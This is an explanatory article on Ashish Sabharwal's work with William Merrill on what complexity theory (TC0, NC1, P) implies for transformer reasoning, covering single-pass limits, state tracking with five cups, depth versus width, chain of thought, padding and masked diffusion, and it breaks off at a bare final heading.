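# Ashish Sabharwal on what expressivity theory implies for the limits of LLM reasoning

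## Sabharwal's question and the complexity theory behind it

Ashish Sabharwal is a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, who studies which problems language models can solve. He uses computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or parallel hardware needed to solve them. He has done most of this work with William Merrill, a researcher who spent two years at Ai2. They have proved limits on what transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, can compute, and have worked out how much more they can compute when allowed to write intermediate steps before answering. The limits hold regardless of training data, so they are relevant to what we can expect from larger models.

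Sabharwal worked on the theory of proofs before he turned to language models. According to AI2's biographical page *Ashish Sabharwal*, he studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, received his doctorate from the University of Washington in 2005, and joined AI2 in mid-2014 after years at Cornell and IBM Watson. His thesis was on propositional proof complexity, which asks how long the shortest proof of a logical statement has to be. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, also titled *Ashish Sabharwal*, lists an early result on proofs whose formulas have bounded depth and a 2013 paper on barriers to running SAT solvers in parallel. SAT solvers are programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. Bounded depth and the limits of parallel computation both come up again in the work on transformers.

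That work began with a conversation between Merrill and Sabharwal in 2021, according to Quanta Magazine's 2024 article *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*. Merrill was about to leave his fellowship at Ai2, where he had analysed older kinds of neural network with methods that didn't suit the transformer well. He and Sabharwal began to suspect that complexity theory might suit it better. Sabharwal told the magazine that the transformer seemed a simple model, so "there must be some limitations that one can just nail down."

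Other statements by him alone are hard to find, and nearly all his published work on the question is joint. dblp lists seven papers that he and Merrill wrote between 2022 and 2025 on the theory of transformers and related networks, two of them with a third author. The bibliography of *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists another from 2026, with Anej Svete, Merrill and Ryan Cotterell. He also took part in a July 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In the seminar's report, *Theory of Neural Language Models* by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, he and three other participants list areas where theory could help people who build language models. They put proofs of impossibility first, because these would keep applied researchers from working towards something no system can do.

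### The transformer as a programmable device

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from other positions in the text, then a feed-forward step transforms each position separately. The weights, which number in the billions in large models, determine what every step computes.

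Training sets a transformer's weights, and it is hard to analyse which weights it will produce. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this difficulty by supposing that someone can set the weights to any values. This makes the transformer architecture a kind of programmable computer, with the weights as its program. The *expressivity* of the architecture is the set of problems that some such program can solve. *Learnability* concerns which of those programs training is likely to find. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar that did not include Sabharwal made much the same distinction and remarked that theorists have done comparatively little work on learnability.

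To prove anything about the machine, one has to fix its resources. The basic quantity is the input length n, in tokens. A "problem" covers inputs of every length, and one set of weights has to handle them all, so n is not a parameter of the transformer, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) stress in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Real models do have a maximum length, but Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) defend the idealisation in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* because the maximum keeps rising and imposing one makes every problem finite. A big enough lookup table solves any finite problem, so the differences between easy and hard problems that the theory studies would disappear.

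*Fixed depth* means that the number of layers does not grow with n. The same stack processes ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

*Log precision* is the assumption that each number inside the model has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n. Naming one position among a million takes 20 bits, and naming one among two million takes 21. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) uses log precision as a compromise between unlimited and constant precision. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold the entire input, and earlier authors had used that kind of assumption to prove that transformers are as powerful as any computer. With a constant number of bits, attention cannot average over a long text, because each of n positions should get a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero for large n.

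Last, the model gets a *single pass*. The input runs through the layers once, and such transformers "answer immediately after reading their input," as Merrill and Sabharwal put it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token it produces, with its earlier tokens added to the input, and this changes the mathematics a good deal.

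### TC0, NC1 and P

Theorists compare such a device to a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates without loops that takes in n bits and outputs an answer. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work simultaneously, so depth corresponds to the time a parallel computation takes and size to the hardware it needs. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each n. Theorists usually also require that a simple procedure can generate the whole family. Without this condition, called uniformity, the family could have built-in answers to problems that no algorithm can solve.

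TC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, using gates that can take any number of inputs and can compute whether most of them are 1. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Despite the constant depth, TC0 includes sorting, integer multiplication and integer division. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, in a single pass, a log-precision transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0.

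In NC1 the depth may grow like the logarithm of n, while each gate takes at most two inputs. With two-input gates this is about the least depth that is any use, since an answer that depends on a million bits needs at least 20 levels of gates merely to be connected to all of them. NC1 contains TC0, because a majority gate unfolds into a logarithmically deep arrangement of two-input gates, and a constant number of these stacked up is still logarithmically deep. P is much roomier: it holds every problem that an ordinary step-by-step algorithm solves in polynomial time. Between NC1 and P comes L, the problems solvable with an amount of working memory proportional to the logarithm of n. In the uniform setting the known inclusions are

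TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P.

Nobody has proved that any of these classes is strictly larger than the one before it. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that no problem in P is known for certain to lie outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. Nearly every statement that a transformer "cannot" do some polynomial-time task therefore depends on a widely supported conjecture. If that conjecture were false, a good deal of apparently sequential work could be done in a constant number of parallel steps, which would shock researchers well beyond the study of language models.

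Completeness connects the classes to particular tasks. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with very little computation. Evaluating a true-or-false formula is complete for NC1, deciding whether a path joins two points of a network is complete for L, and solving a system of linear equations is complete for P. If a TC0 circuit family could solve linear equations, putting the translation in front of it would solve every problem in P, and the two classes would be equal. So if TC0 and P differ, no single-pass transformer of the kind described solves linear equations exactly on all inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal also argue that, because TC0 lies inside L, whatever such a transformer computes is no harder than checking whether two points of a network are connected, despite the transformer's enormous number of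 weights.

### Five cups

A recurring example in this literature is a shell game. Five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone reads out a list of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 3 turns ABCDE into CBADE. Swapping 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping 2 and 4 gives CDEBA, so cup A has moved from the first position to the last. The order of the swaps matters. If 3 and 5 had been swapped first, A would have finished in the middle. The problem is to give the final row for a list of swaps of any length.

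This is *state tracking*, computing the final state of a system after a sequence of updates. It is easy to do one step at a time, because there are only 120 possible rows and a device can store the current one and update it at each swap. It is faster to work in parallel, combining neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements and then combining neighbouring rearrangements, which reduces 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows like the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the problem in NC1. David Barrington showed in 1989 that the five-cup problem (known as the word problem for the group S5) is complete for NC1, so a constant-depth method, one that needs the same number of rounds for every length, would bring all of NC1 into TC0.

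Some state tracking is easier. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a light switch and a list of flips, where the order is irrelevant and TC0 circuits can find the answer by counting the flips. With four cups the order does matter, but constant depth still suffices because the possible rearrangements have an algebraic structure that rearrangements of five cups lack.

The cup problem matters because it appears in tasks people care about. Merrill and colleagues show how to translate any rearrangement of five items into a fixed series of chess moves that rearranges five pieces in the same way. Any system that could report the position after every possible game could therefore solve the cup problem. Their proof requires a notation that records only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Standard notation also gives the type of piece, which may make the task easier. The same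 problem arises in programs that swap the entries of a list and in stories where five people keep trading coins.

It is less clear how often ordinary code reaches this level. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates to a program's variables into four levels: setting a value once, overwriting it with a new value, changing it based on its current value (x = x + 5), and changing it based on another variable, as in a swap. Only the last level includes the five-cup problem. A program that only assigns new values to its variables can be long and tedious to follow without being hard in Barrington's sense.

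### Four claims about failure

Someone who hears that "transformers cannot track five cups" might take it to mean any of these:

1. No setting of the weights solves the problem at every input length.
2. This model, with the weights it has, will get this list of swaps wrong.
3. Training will not find weights that solve the problem.
4. A deployed system, with its written reasoning and its tools, will fail at the task.

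An expressivity bound only rules out a single set of weights that works at every length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then a transformer with any given weights, answering in a single pass, will get the final row wrong for some list. That list may differ from one set of weights to another. Each set of weights must also fail on infinitely many lists, because a finite number of errors could be corrected with a finite table, which would give a TC0 solution. But the errors may begin at a length that nobody ever uses.

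So the bound does not predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their negative results are asymptotic and concern exact solutions, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small. Daniel Hsu, a machine-learning researcher at Columbia University, similarly told Quanta that there may be "special cases of the problem that it could handle just fine." Finding where a particular model fails requires testing it, as the 2026 benchmark did with a range of Gemini, Claude and GPT models. They handled the two simpler kinds of update well, but on the hardest problems their accuracy dropped to near zero as the lists grew longer. That result agrees with the theory, though the theory could not have been used to predict the length at which accuracy dropped.

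If no weights solve a problem at every input length, training cannot find any, though it may still find weights that are right at every length used in practice. Even when weights that solve it at every length exist, training may not find them. Strobl and colleagues report an example in parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Theorists have constructed a transformer that recognises parity, but in experiments transformers failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

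Deployed systems are even further from the theorem's setting. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a model that conditions on its own earlier output falls outside their formal setting, and most current systems do this when they reason in writing. Many can also run code. A program of a few lines can store the row of cups, apply the swaps in order and get the right answer at any length that fits in memory. A model that writes and runs this program passes the sequential work to an ordinary processor.

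## Can a larger transformer escape the sequential limit?

A developer can enlarge a transformer by adding layers or by widening them, so that each token gets a longer list of numbers, and usually trains the larger model on more text. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that width and data will not let a transformer track the five cups at every length in a single pass, but that a modest number of extra layers will extend its reach to very long lists. The case for the limit has three premises:

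1. In a single pass, a log-precision transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0.
2. The five-cup problem is complete for NC1.
3. TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

If all three are true, every such transformer gets the final row wrong for some lists of swaps, regardless of its parameter count or training data. Only the claim that TC0 and NC1 differ is still a conjecture.

### Why a single pass stays in TC0

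Merrill and Sabharwal's proof in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* replaces each part of a transformer with a small circuit. Under log precision, each number inside the model has c log n bits for some constant c, so it can take at most n^c different values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of such a number with a lookup table. The table has one gate for each possible input and one gate for each output bit, which turns on when any of the inputs that should set that bit occurs. The table is three gates deep and polynomial in size, however complicated the function is.

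In an attention step, the transformer scores each pair of positions, adds up the scores, uses the total to turn them into weights, and adds up the weighted contents of all the positions. Lookup tables can do the scoring, the weighting, and the feedforward step that follows. The sums run over n positions, which is too many for a table, but circuits with majority gates can add n numbers in constant depth. If an addition circuit has depth s, one layer of the transformer needs 9 + 2s levels of gates. A transformer with d layers needs 3 + (9 + 2s)d levels, with the extra 3 used to turn tokens into numbers. This total does not depend on n. The rest of the proof shows that a simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths.

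The weights affect only the contents of the tables, so for a given number of layers, a model with a trillion parameters needs a circuit no deeper than one with a thousand.

The result does not depend on assuming log precision. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which is stricter than log precision for very long inputs, but the difference hardly matters at practical lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, calculate that a common 16-bit format can spread attention evenly over about 10^42 tokens. More precision does not help transformers escape the limit. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the bound to numbers whose bits grow as any fixed power of the input length n, which for a thousand tokens could mean a million bits per number. This leaves out only standard transformers whose "yes" and "no" outputs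 are too close together for any such number of bits to tell apart.

### The unproved premise

As of the summer of 2026, nobody had shown that TC0 differs from NC1. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving superpolynomial lower bounds against general TC0 circuits a central open problem, and notes that researchers lack strong bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta described whether TC0 equals P as an open question, which is further evidence because a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have answered it.

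In November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. Neither result decides whether TC0 equals NC1. But the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the exponent was 2 (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*), and the belief that TC0 and NC1 differ rests on the same kind of expert confidence. The question may also be settled soon, now that AI systems are proving lower bounds of a kind Aaronson had expected to be nearly as hard as P ≠ NP.

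A few limits can be proved without the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal tightened the uniformity condition in their bound, and an older theorem then implies that no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones in a single pass. (The permanent is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus.) More width or data would not change this. But the permanent is very hard to compute, so failure on it tells us little about the cups. Sabharwal also took part in a Dagstuhl working group that looked for further unconditional limits. According to Barcelo and colleagues, the group could not settle whether narrow transformers with three layers can do a particular lookup task that those with two cannot. Unconditional proofs are still far from covering models with 80 layers.

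### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, the feature that made transformers successful. The whole text is available during training, so a transformer can process every position at once and developers can spread the work over many processors. Chiang told Quanta Magazine that training very large models would not be practical otherwise. But a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in a fixed number of parallel rounds, and TC0 is roughly the class of problems that can be solved that way.

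From this, Merrill and Sabharwal "speculatively" proposed a *parallelism tradeoff*, under which any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limitations. If training at massive scale requires parallelism, the weakness would apply to the whole approach of scaling up, and a better variant of the transformer would not remove it. They also mentioned that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the range of solutions, though they had no evidence for this.

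State-space models are a good test of the idea. These are language models that read a text from left to right and keep a running state h, a list of numbers that they update at every token:

h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i

Here x_i is the current token, the matrix A_i transforms the old state, and B_i adds the new information. Because this update is linear, the state can be written as a sum of earlier inputs, each multiplied by all the A matrices that came after it. A computer can calculate these products in parallel, even though the update looks like the obvious way to track cups and some researchers had suggested that such models would be better at sequential problems than transformers.

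Merrill and colleagues proved that TC0 can compute the products in two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it only rescales each entry of the state. Unlike swaps, these rescalings give the same result in any order. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the Mamba bound to much higher precision. A model can avoid this limit if A is a full matrix that depends on the token. Each swap can then be a matrix that exchanges two entries of the state, so one layer can track any number of swaps.

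Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on three problems with 60 possible states each. The first, A5, uses the rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. It is as hard as the full cup problem. In the second, A4 × Z5, order matters but TC0 circuits suffice. The third is addition modulo 60. For each list length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy. A traditional recurrent network and the state-space model with full matrices needed one layer at every list length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the A5 lists grew.

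So S4 and Mamba support the tradeoff, because they look recurrent but are as parallelizable as transformers and have the same limit. The model with full matrices can escape the limit and still be highly parallel, since a computer can multiply n matrices in pairs, which takes about log n rounds instead of a constant number. In a tutorial at Dagstuhl, Merrill listed RWKV-7, a related model with seven billion parameters that can express the cup problem and performs well as a language model. An architecture has to give up some parallelism to track cups, but it can keep enough for developers to train it at scale, so the 2022 paper's suggestion that any massively scaled-up model would probably have restrictions like the transformer's looks too broad.

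### Depth and width

Transformers can make a similar trade-off by using more layers for longer inputs. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 rounds for 1,048,576, so doubling the number of rounds squares the number of swaps that can be handled.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can carry out this method with a fixed number of layers per round. Much of the difficulty is in working out when each position should combine its result with another. For this, the transformer divides small integers, which they showed seven layers can do. Their construction uses the same weights for every input length, unlike an earlier one by other researchers, and repeats a block of eight layers once per round. If the layers may differ from one another, four per round plus five extra are enough, so 45 layers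 can handle 1,024 tokens and 85 can handle about a million. The theorem covers any system with a fixed, finite number of states.

They proved a similar result for deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. A path of at most eight steps exists if some midpoint is within four steps of both ends, so each round doubles the length of path that the transformer can detect. Two layers per round plus 18 more are enough, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. However, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens for n points, which is about two million for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer case is impractical.

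Increasing width has no comparable effect, because a wider layer adds gates to each level of the circuit but doesn't add levels. A transformer whose width grows as any fixed power of n can still solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, tracking cups with a fixed number of layers would require width to grow faster than every power of n.

To see whether trained models behave this way, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million A5 lists of up to 1,024 tokens. In one series they kept the width at 512 and used between 6 and 24 layers. In the other they kept 6 layers and used widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. For each size they took the best of several training runs and found the last position n at which the model was still at least 95% accurate. The fitted relationships were

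- for depth d: d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)
- for width w: n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

Each doubling of the list therefore took about 4.8 more layers, while each doubling of the width added only about seven tokens. By these fits, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 can handle about 23 tokens. Going to 24 layers or doubling the width would each roughly quadruple the number of parameters in the layers, but the extra layers raise the limit to about 310 tokens and the extra width raises it only to about 30. The width formula rests on just four sizes, so extrapolating far from them would be unwise.

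The 4.8 layers per doubling are close to the four in the theoretical construction. But for a given number of layers, the trained models handled much longer inputs than the construction guarantees, which is only 16 tokens for 24 layers. They may have found a method that needs fewer layers for short lists, and they were also allowed some errors. Some setting of the weights can certainly handle the theoretical lengths, and a model may well be able to handle longer ones.

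### Inputs of realistic length

Real inputs have a maximum length, and for any maximum length the TC0 bound rules out nothing. The depth result largely supports this objection and shows how many layers are enough for a given length. By the formula for layers that may differ, 32 layers, as in Ai2's OLMo 7B, are enough for 64 tokens, and 80 layers, as in the largest of the Llama models that the paper discusses, are enough for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it allows a fractional number of rounds.) If a model with 80 layers loses track of the cups after a few hundred swaps, its architecture is probably not the reason, and its training is a more likely one. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, depth must keep growing with the length of the list, but not necessarily as fast as the logarithm. The evidence for that rate comes from the experiments.

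Daniel Hsu objects that a model might handle special cases perfectly well. The theorem allows this because it is a worst-case result, which guarantees only that each transformer fails on some lists. Those lists could be rare in other problems, but they are not rare in the cup problem. Any list of rearrangements can be made completely random by adding a random shuffle after each one and building the reversal of that shuffle into the next rearrangement. Undoing the last shuffle in the new list's final row gives the answer to the original list. A method that worked on most random lists would therefore work on every list, given a few repeats and a majority vote. Hsu's point still applies to ordinary text and code, which are far from random. Many programs mostly overwrite variables with new values, and such code cannot encode the five-cup problem, however long it is.

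Some systems, such as four cups, have an algebraic structure that allows a shortcut, so a transformer can find the final state with a constant number of layers however long the list is. Chiang points out that every problem with finitely many states is either NC1-complete or in a smaller class, ACC0, and that an idealised transformer with suitable position encodings can solve every problem in ACC0. Yet the transformers that Merrill and colleagues trained also needed more layers for longer lists on A4 × Z5, even though that problem is in ACC0. They leave open whether the transformers could not express a shortcut or training did not find one. Chiang's classification favours the second explanation.

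Another objection is that the theory measures difficulty by the wrong quantity. At Dagstuhl, Clayton Sanford of Google asked what the right scale parameter would be "if not context length", and suggested stating results in terms of a compute budget. The depth theorem partly does this, since developers can use it to decide whether to add parameters through depth or width for this kind of problem. However, it has no term for training time or data, and it still measures difficulty by input length. A long novel in which five people trade coins thirty times is a long input but a short state-tracking problem. Sabharwal seems to have had related concerns. Barcelo and colleagues record that he proposed a seminar topic of identifying and starting to fill the gaps between the models that theorists analyse and those that practitioners deploy.

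Extra layers also help much less with some other problems, such as circuit evaluation, which means computing a Boolean circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its inputs. This problem is complete for P, and most complexity theorists doubt that every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. Merrill and Sabharwal note that if those theorists are right, a transformer could not evaluate circuits of every size even if its depth grew as a fixed power of log n.

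## What reasoning steps at inference time add, and what they cost

The single-pass limits no longer apply once a model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. In one pass, a layer's output can feed only the layers above it, so a model with 32 layers gets 32 sequential steps. A generated token goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the previous one, and the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the chain of thought.

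The five cups need only a simple version of this. After reading n swaps, the model writes the row that results from the first swap, then the row after the second, and so on. For each new row, it needs only the row it just wrote and the next swap. Attention finds the swap, and the feed-forward step looks up the new row in a table of 1,200 entries, one for each combination of the 120 possible rows and 10 possible swaps. In their paper on chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this works for any system with a fixed number of states, using n + 1 tokens and a fixed number of layers.

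### Simulating a Turing machine

Many algorithms need a memory that grows with the input. A program searching a network, for example, has to record the points it has visited. To cover such algorithms, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a sequential computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that sits on one cell at a time. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a finite table of rules, which specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state.

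A transformer cannot overwrite a token once it has generated it, so the construction never stores the tape as such. Each token records one change: the symbol written, the move and the new state. To produce the next token, the model does the following:

1. It finds the head. Attention averages all the moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. At token i this gives h/i, where h is the head's position.
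2. It reads the symbol under the head. Attention looks for the latest step at which the head was on cell h and copies the symbol written there. If there is no such step, the cell is blank. (The input has a separate read-only tape, which attention reads directly.)
3. It applies the rule, which the feed-forward step looks up in the table.
4. It outputs a token with the new symbol, move and state.

Suppose the head starts on cell 0 and writes A, B and C in three steps, moving right after A, right after B and left after C. The moves add up to +1, so the head is on cell 1. The machine last wrote to that cell in the second step, so it reads B.

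Comparing positions is the hard part because the averages have different denominators. Position 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/50 at the fiftieth. Merrill and Sabharwal use the transformer's normalisation step to scale the pair (h/i, 1/i) to a fixed length, where h is the position and i is the token number. This pair points in the same direction as (h, 1), so the i cancels out, and two scaled pairs match perfectly only if their positions are equal. A small penalty that shrinks with each token ensures that the latest match scores highest.

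Log precision is enough because the tape is spread over many tokens. In the Dagstuhl tutorial that Barcelo and colleagues record, Merrill contrasted this with a classic construction for recurrent networks, in which precision must grow in proportion to the running time.

The proof uses an idealised transformer, whose attention ignores every position except the best-scoring ones and whose normalisation step is slightly more flexible than usual. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, obtained a similar simulation with ordinary softmax attention and rounded numbers. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. The main conclusion therefore holds under more realistic assumptions, though longer computations need a somewhat larger model, whose depth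 and width grow with the logarithm of the running time.

### How much each length of chain adds

A transformer that generates a chain of t tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine. A Turing machine can also simulate the transformer on an input of n tokens, using n + t passes that each look back over at most n + t positions, or about (n + t)² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. If t is at most a fixed power of n, both simulations take polynomial time, so transformers with polynomially long chains solve exactly the problems in P. These include circuit evaluation, which extra layers probably cannot handle at every size. They exclude any problem that requires exponential time, because the chain would also have to be exponentially long.

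Transformers can solve NC1-complete problems, such as the five cups, with reasoning chains whose length is proportional to the input length n. They can decide whether a directed path joins two points of a network in at most about n² tokens, or about a million for an input of length 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

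Logarithmic chains add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal first showed that they stay within L, and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues then tightened this bound to TC0. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the input length n is 1,024. A chain of 10 tokens has only 1,024 possible versions, so a circuit can check them all in parallel, which keeps its depth constant. For every token in each version, it checks whether the transformer would have written that token after the ones before it. Exactly one version passes every check, and the circuit outputs that version's answer. With k possible tokens and a chain of c log₂ n tokens, there are n^(c log₂ k) versions, which is still polynomial in n.

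This result describes how the circuit's size grows, and the circuit may still be extremely large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 chains of length 10. So a short chain could save a lot of work even on a problem that is already in TC0.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much trained models depend on the contents of the chain. The researchers trained small transformers on A5, the version of the cup problem with 60 possible states, to write the running result after each rearrangement. The models were right every time on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than guessing. Limited expressivity cannot explain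 this last failure, since a transformer can easily combine two rearrangements in one pass.

### Chains shorter than the input

The enumeration argument fails for slightly longer chains. A chain of (log₂ n)² tokens has 100 tokens when n = 1,024, and even with only two possible tokens, there are about 10^30 such chains. The number of possible chains of this length grows faster than any fixed power of n. At Dagstuhl, Sabharwal, Merrill and four others formed a working group to study chains whose length is between logarithmic and linear in n.

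They dealt with part of the range by padding the problem, a standard trick. If a list of 1,000 swaps is followed by 999,000 copies of a meaningless symbol, the input has a million tokens, but the model still needs only about 1,000 reasoning tokens, the square root of the input length. The padded problem is still NC1-complete, because adding the symbols turns an ordinary list into a padded one. With more padding, the chain can be as short as any fixed root of the input length. The trick also works for P-complete problems, so some of the hardest problems in P need only such short chains.

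The result is artificial, because the padding lengthens the input without making the swaps easier to track. It still rules out a general theorem that chains shorter than the input add nothing. The long novel with only thirty coin trades resembles the padded list, so a model might follow the trades with a chain far shorter than the text.

Barcelo and colleagues report that nobody yet knows whether transformers with chains whose length is a fixed power of log n can solve anything outside TC0. They expected to be able to show that such transformers stay within NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in a number of rounds that is a fixed power of log n. They also found that (log n)² tokens are enough to add n numbers of log n bits each. This problem is in TC0, but it is not known whether a fixed-depth transformer can solve it in a single pass, so short chains may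 add power even inside TC0.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for parity, multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a directed path joins two points. Their proofs don't rely on unproved conjectures, but they do assume that each attention head reads exactly one position.

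In their argument for parity, they fix some of the input bits so that the heads attend to those bits. Each number inside the model then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer. But most of the input bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity, so a chain that short cannot compute parity correctly.

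A transformer whose heads can average over many positions can express parity without a chain. So the linear bound for parity comes from the restriction on the heads, and it may not hold for real models. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve these problems with much shorter chains. Their experiments suggest that chains may shorten only modestly. On strings of up to 500 bits, trained transformers still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third intermediate parity, but not when they skipped many more.

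### The cost, and more parallel alternatives

A model cannot start on a token until it has finished the one before. Tracking a million swaps by writing every row therefore takes a million successive passes, whereas combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs takes 20 rounds. The growing chain also takes up memory. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a model can reduce this by periodically replacing its chain with a summary. The text it must keep in context is then proportional to the algorithm's memory use rather than its running time, but it still generates about as many tokens.

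Merrill told Quanta Magazine that chain of thought is one way around the limits of a single step, but "it might not be the most economical way." Sabharwal has since studied more parallel methods, both with Merrill and with Anej Svete, who was an intern at Ai2. Their results compare as follows, where d is any fixed whole number:

| Method | Successive rounds | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
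| Padding tokens | constant | exactly TC0 |
| Looping with padding | about (log n)^d | exactly TC^d |
| Masked diffusion | about (log n)^d | exactly AC^d |
| Chain of thought | about log n | some or all of TC0 |
| Chain of thought | polynomial | exactly P |

TC^d is like TC0 but allows circuits of depth (log n)^d, and AC^d is TC^d without majority gates. The union of either family over all d is NC.

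Padding tokens are blanks added after the input. Because they are fixed in advance, the model can process them all in one pass. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with polynomially many padding tokens can solve every problem in TC0. For an input of length n, n² blanks are enough for each to stand for one pair of positions, so the model can test a condition on every pair at once. With n^k blanks, it can do this for every combination of k positions. Each layer then evaluates one level of a logical formula, and formulas that can express "for most pairs" are enough to define all of TC0. But a transformer with polynomially many blanks can still solve only problems in TC0, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, padding alone cannot solve the cup problem.

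Looping, which Merrill and Sabharwal had already used to track the cups in about log n rounds, adds depth without adding parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal reach TC^d by combining looping with padding, which lets the model translate a problem into a circuit and evaluate it by repeating its layers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, including Sabharwal, 2026) found that these results hold for several kinds of attention and for models of different widths. Depth and numerical precision do matter. With a constant number of bits of precision, a padded transformer can no longer compute the equivalent of majority gates, and its power falls to AC0.

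A masked diffusion model starts with a row of masked positions and fills in several at each step, so it can work on separate parts of a problem at the same time. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that these models are equivalent to padded looped transformers, apart from a logarithmic factor in the amount of padding. Masked diffusion models can track the cups in about log n steps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain of thought with log n tokens cannot do the same, a limitation the paper calls the "sequentiality bottleneck".

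Their result assumes that the model chooses well which positions to fill and can revise earlier choices. If it picked positions at random and predicted each one perfectly, it would be no more powerful than a single pass, because it would have to be able to predict the final answer first. He and colleagues also point out that diffusion models use a number of steps fixed in advance. A model with a fixed number of steps still has the single-pass limit, however many positions it fills at once.

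So Merrill's remark applies well to the cups, where the parallel methods need far fewer rounds, but probably not to circuit evaluation or linear programming, which are P-complete. If NC and P differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no method in the table solves these problems in a number of rounds that is a fixed power of log n. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that ordinary chain of thought is more efficient for such problems, because a diffusion model cannot reuse its earlier computations in the same way.

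### The Riemann hypothesis

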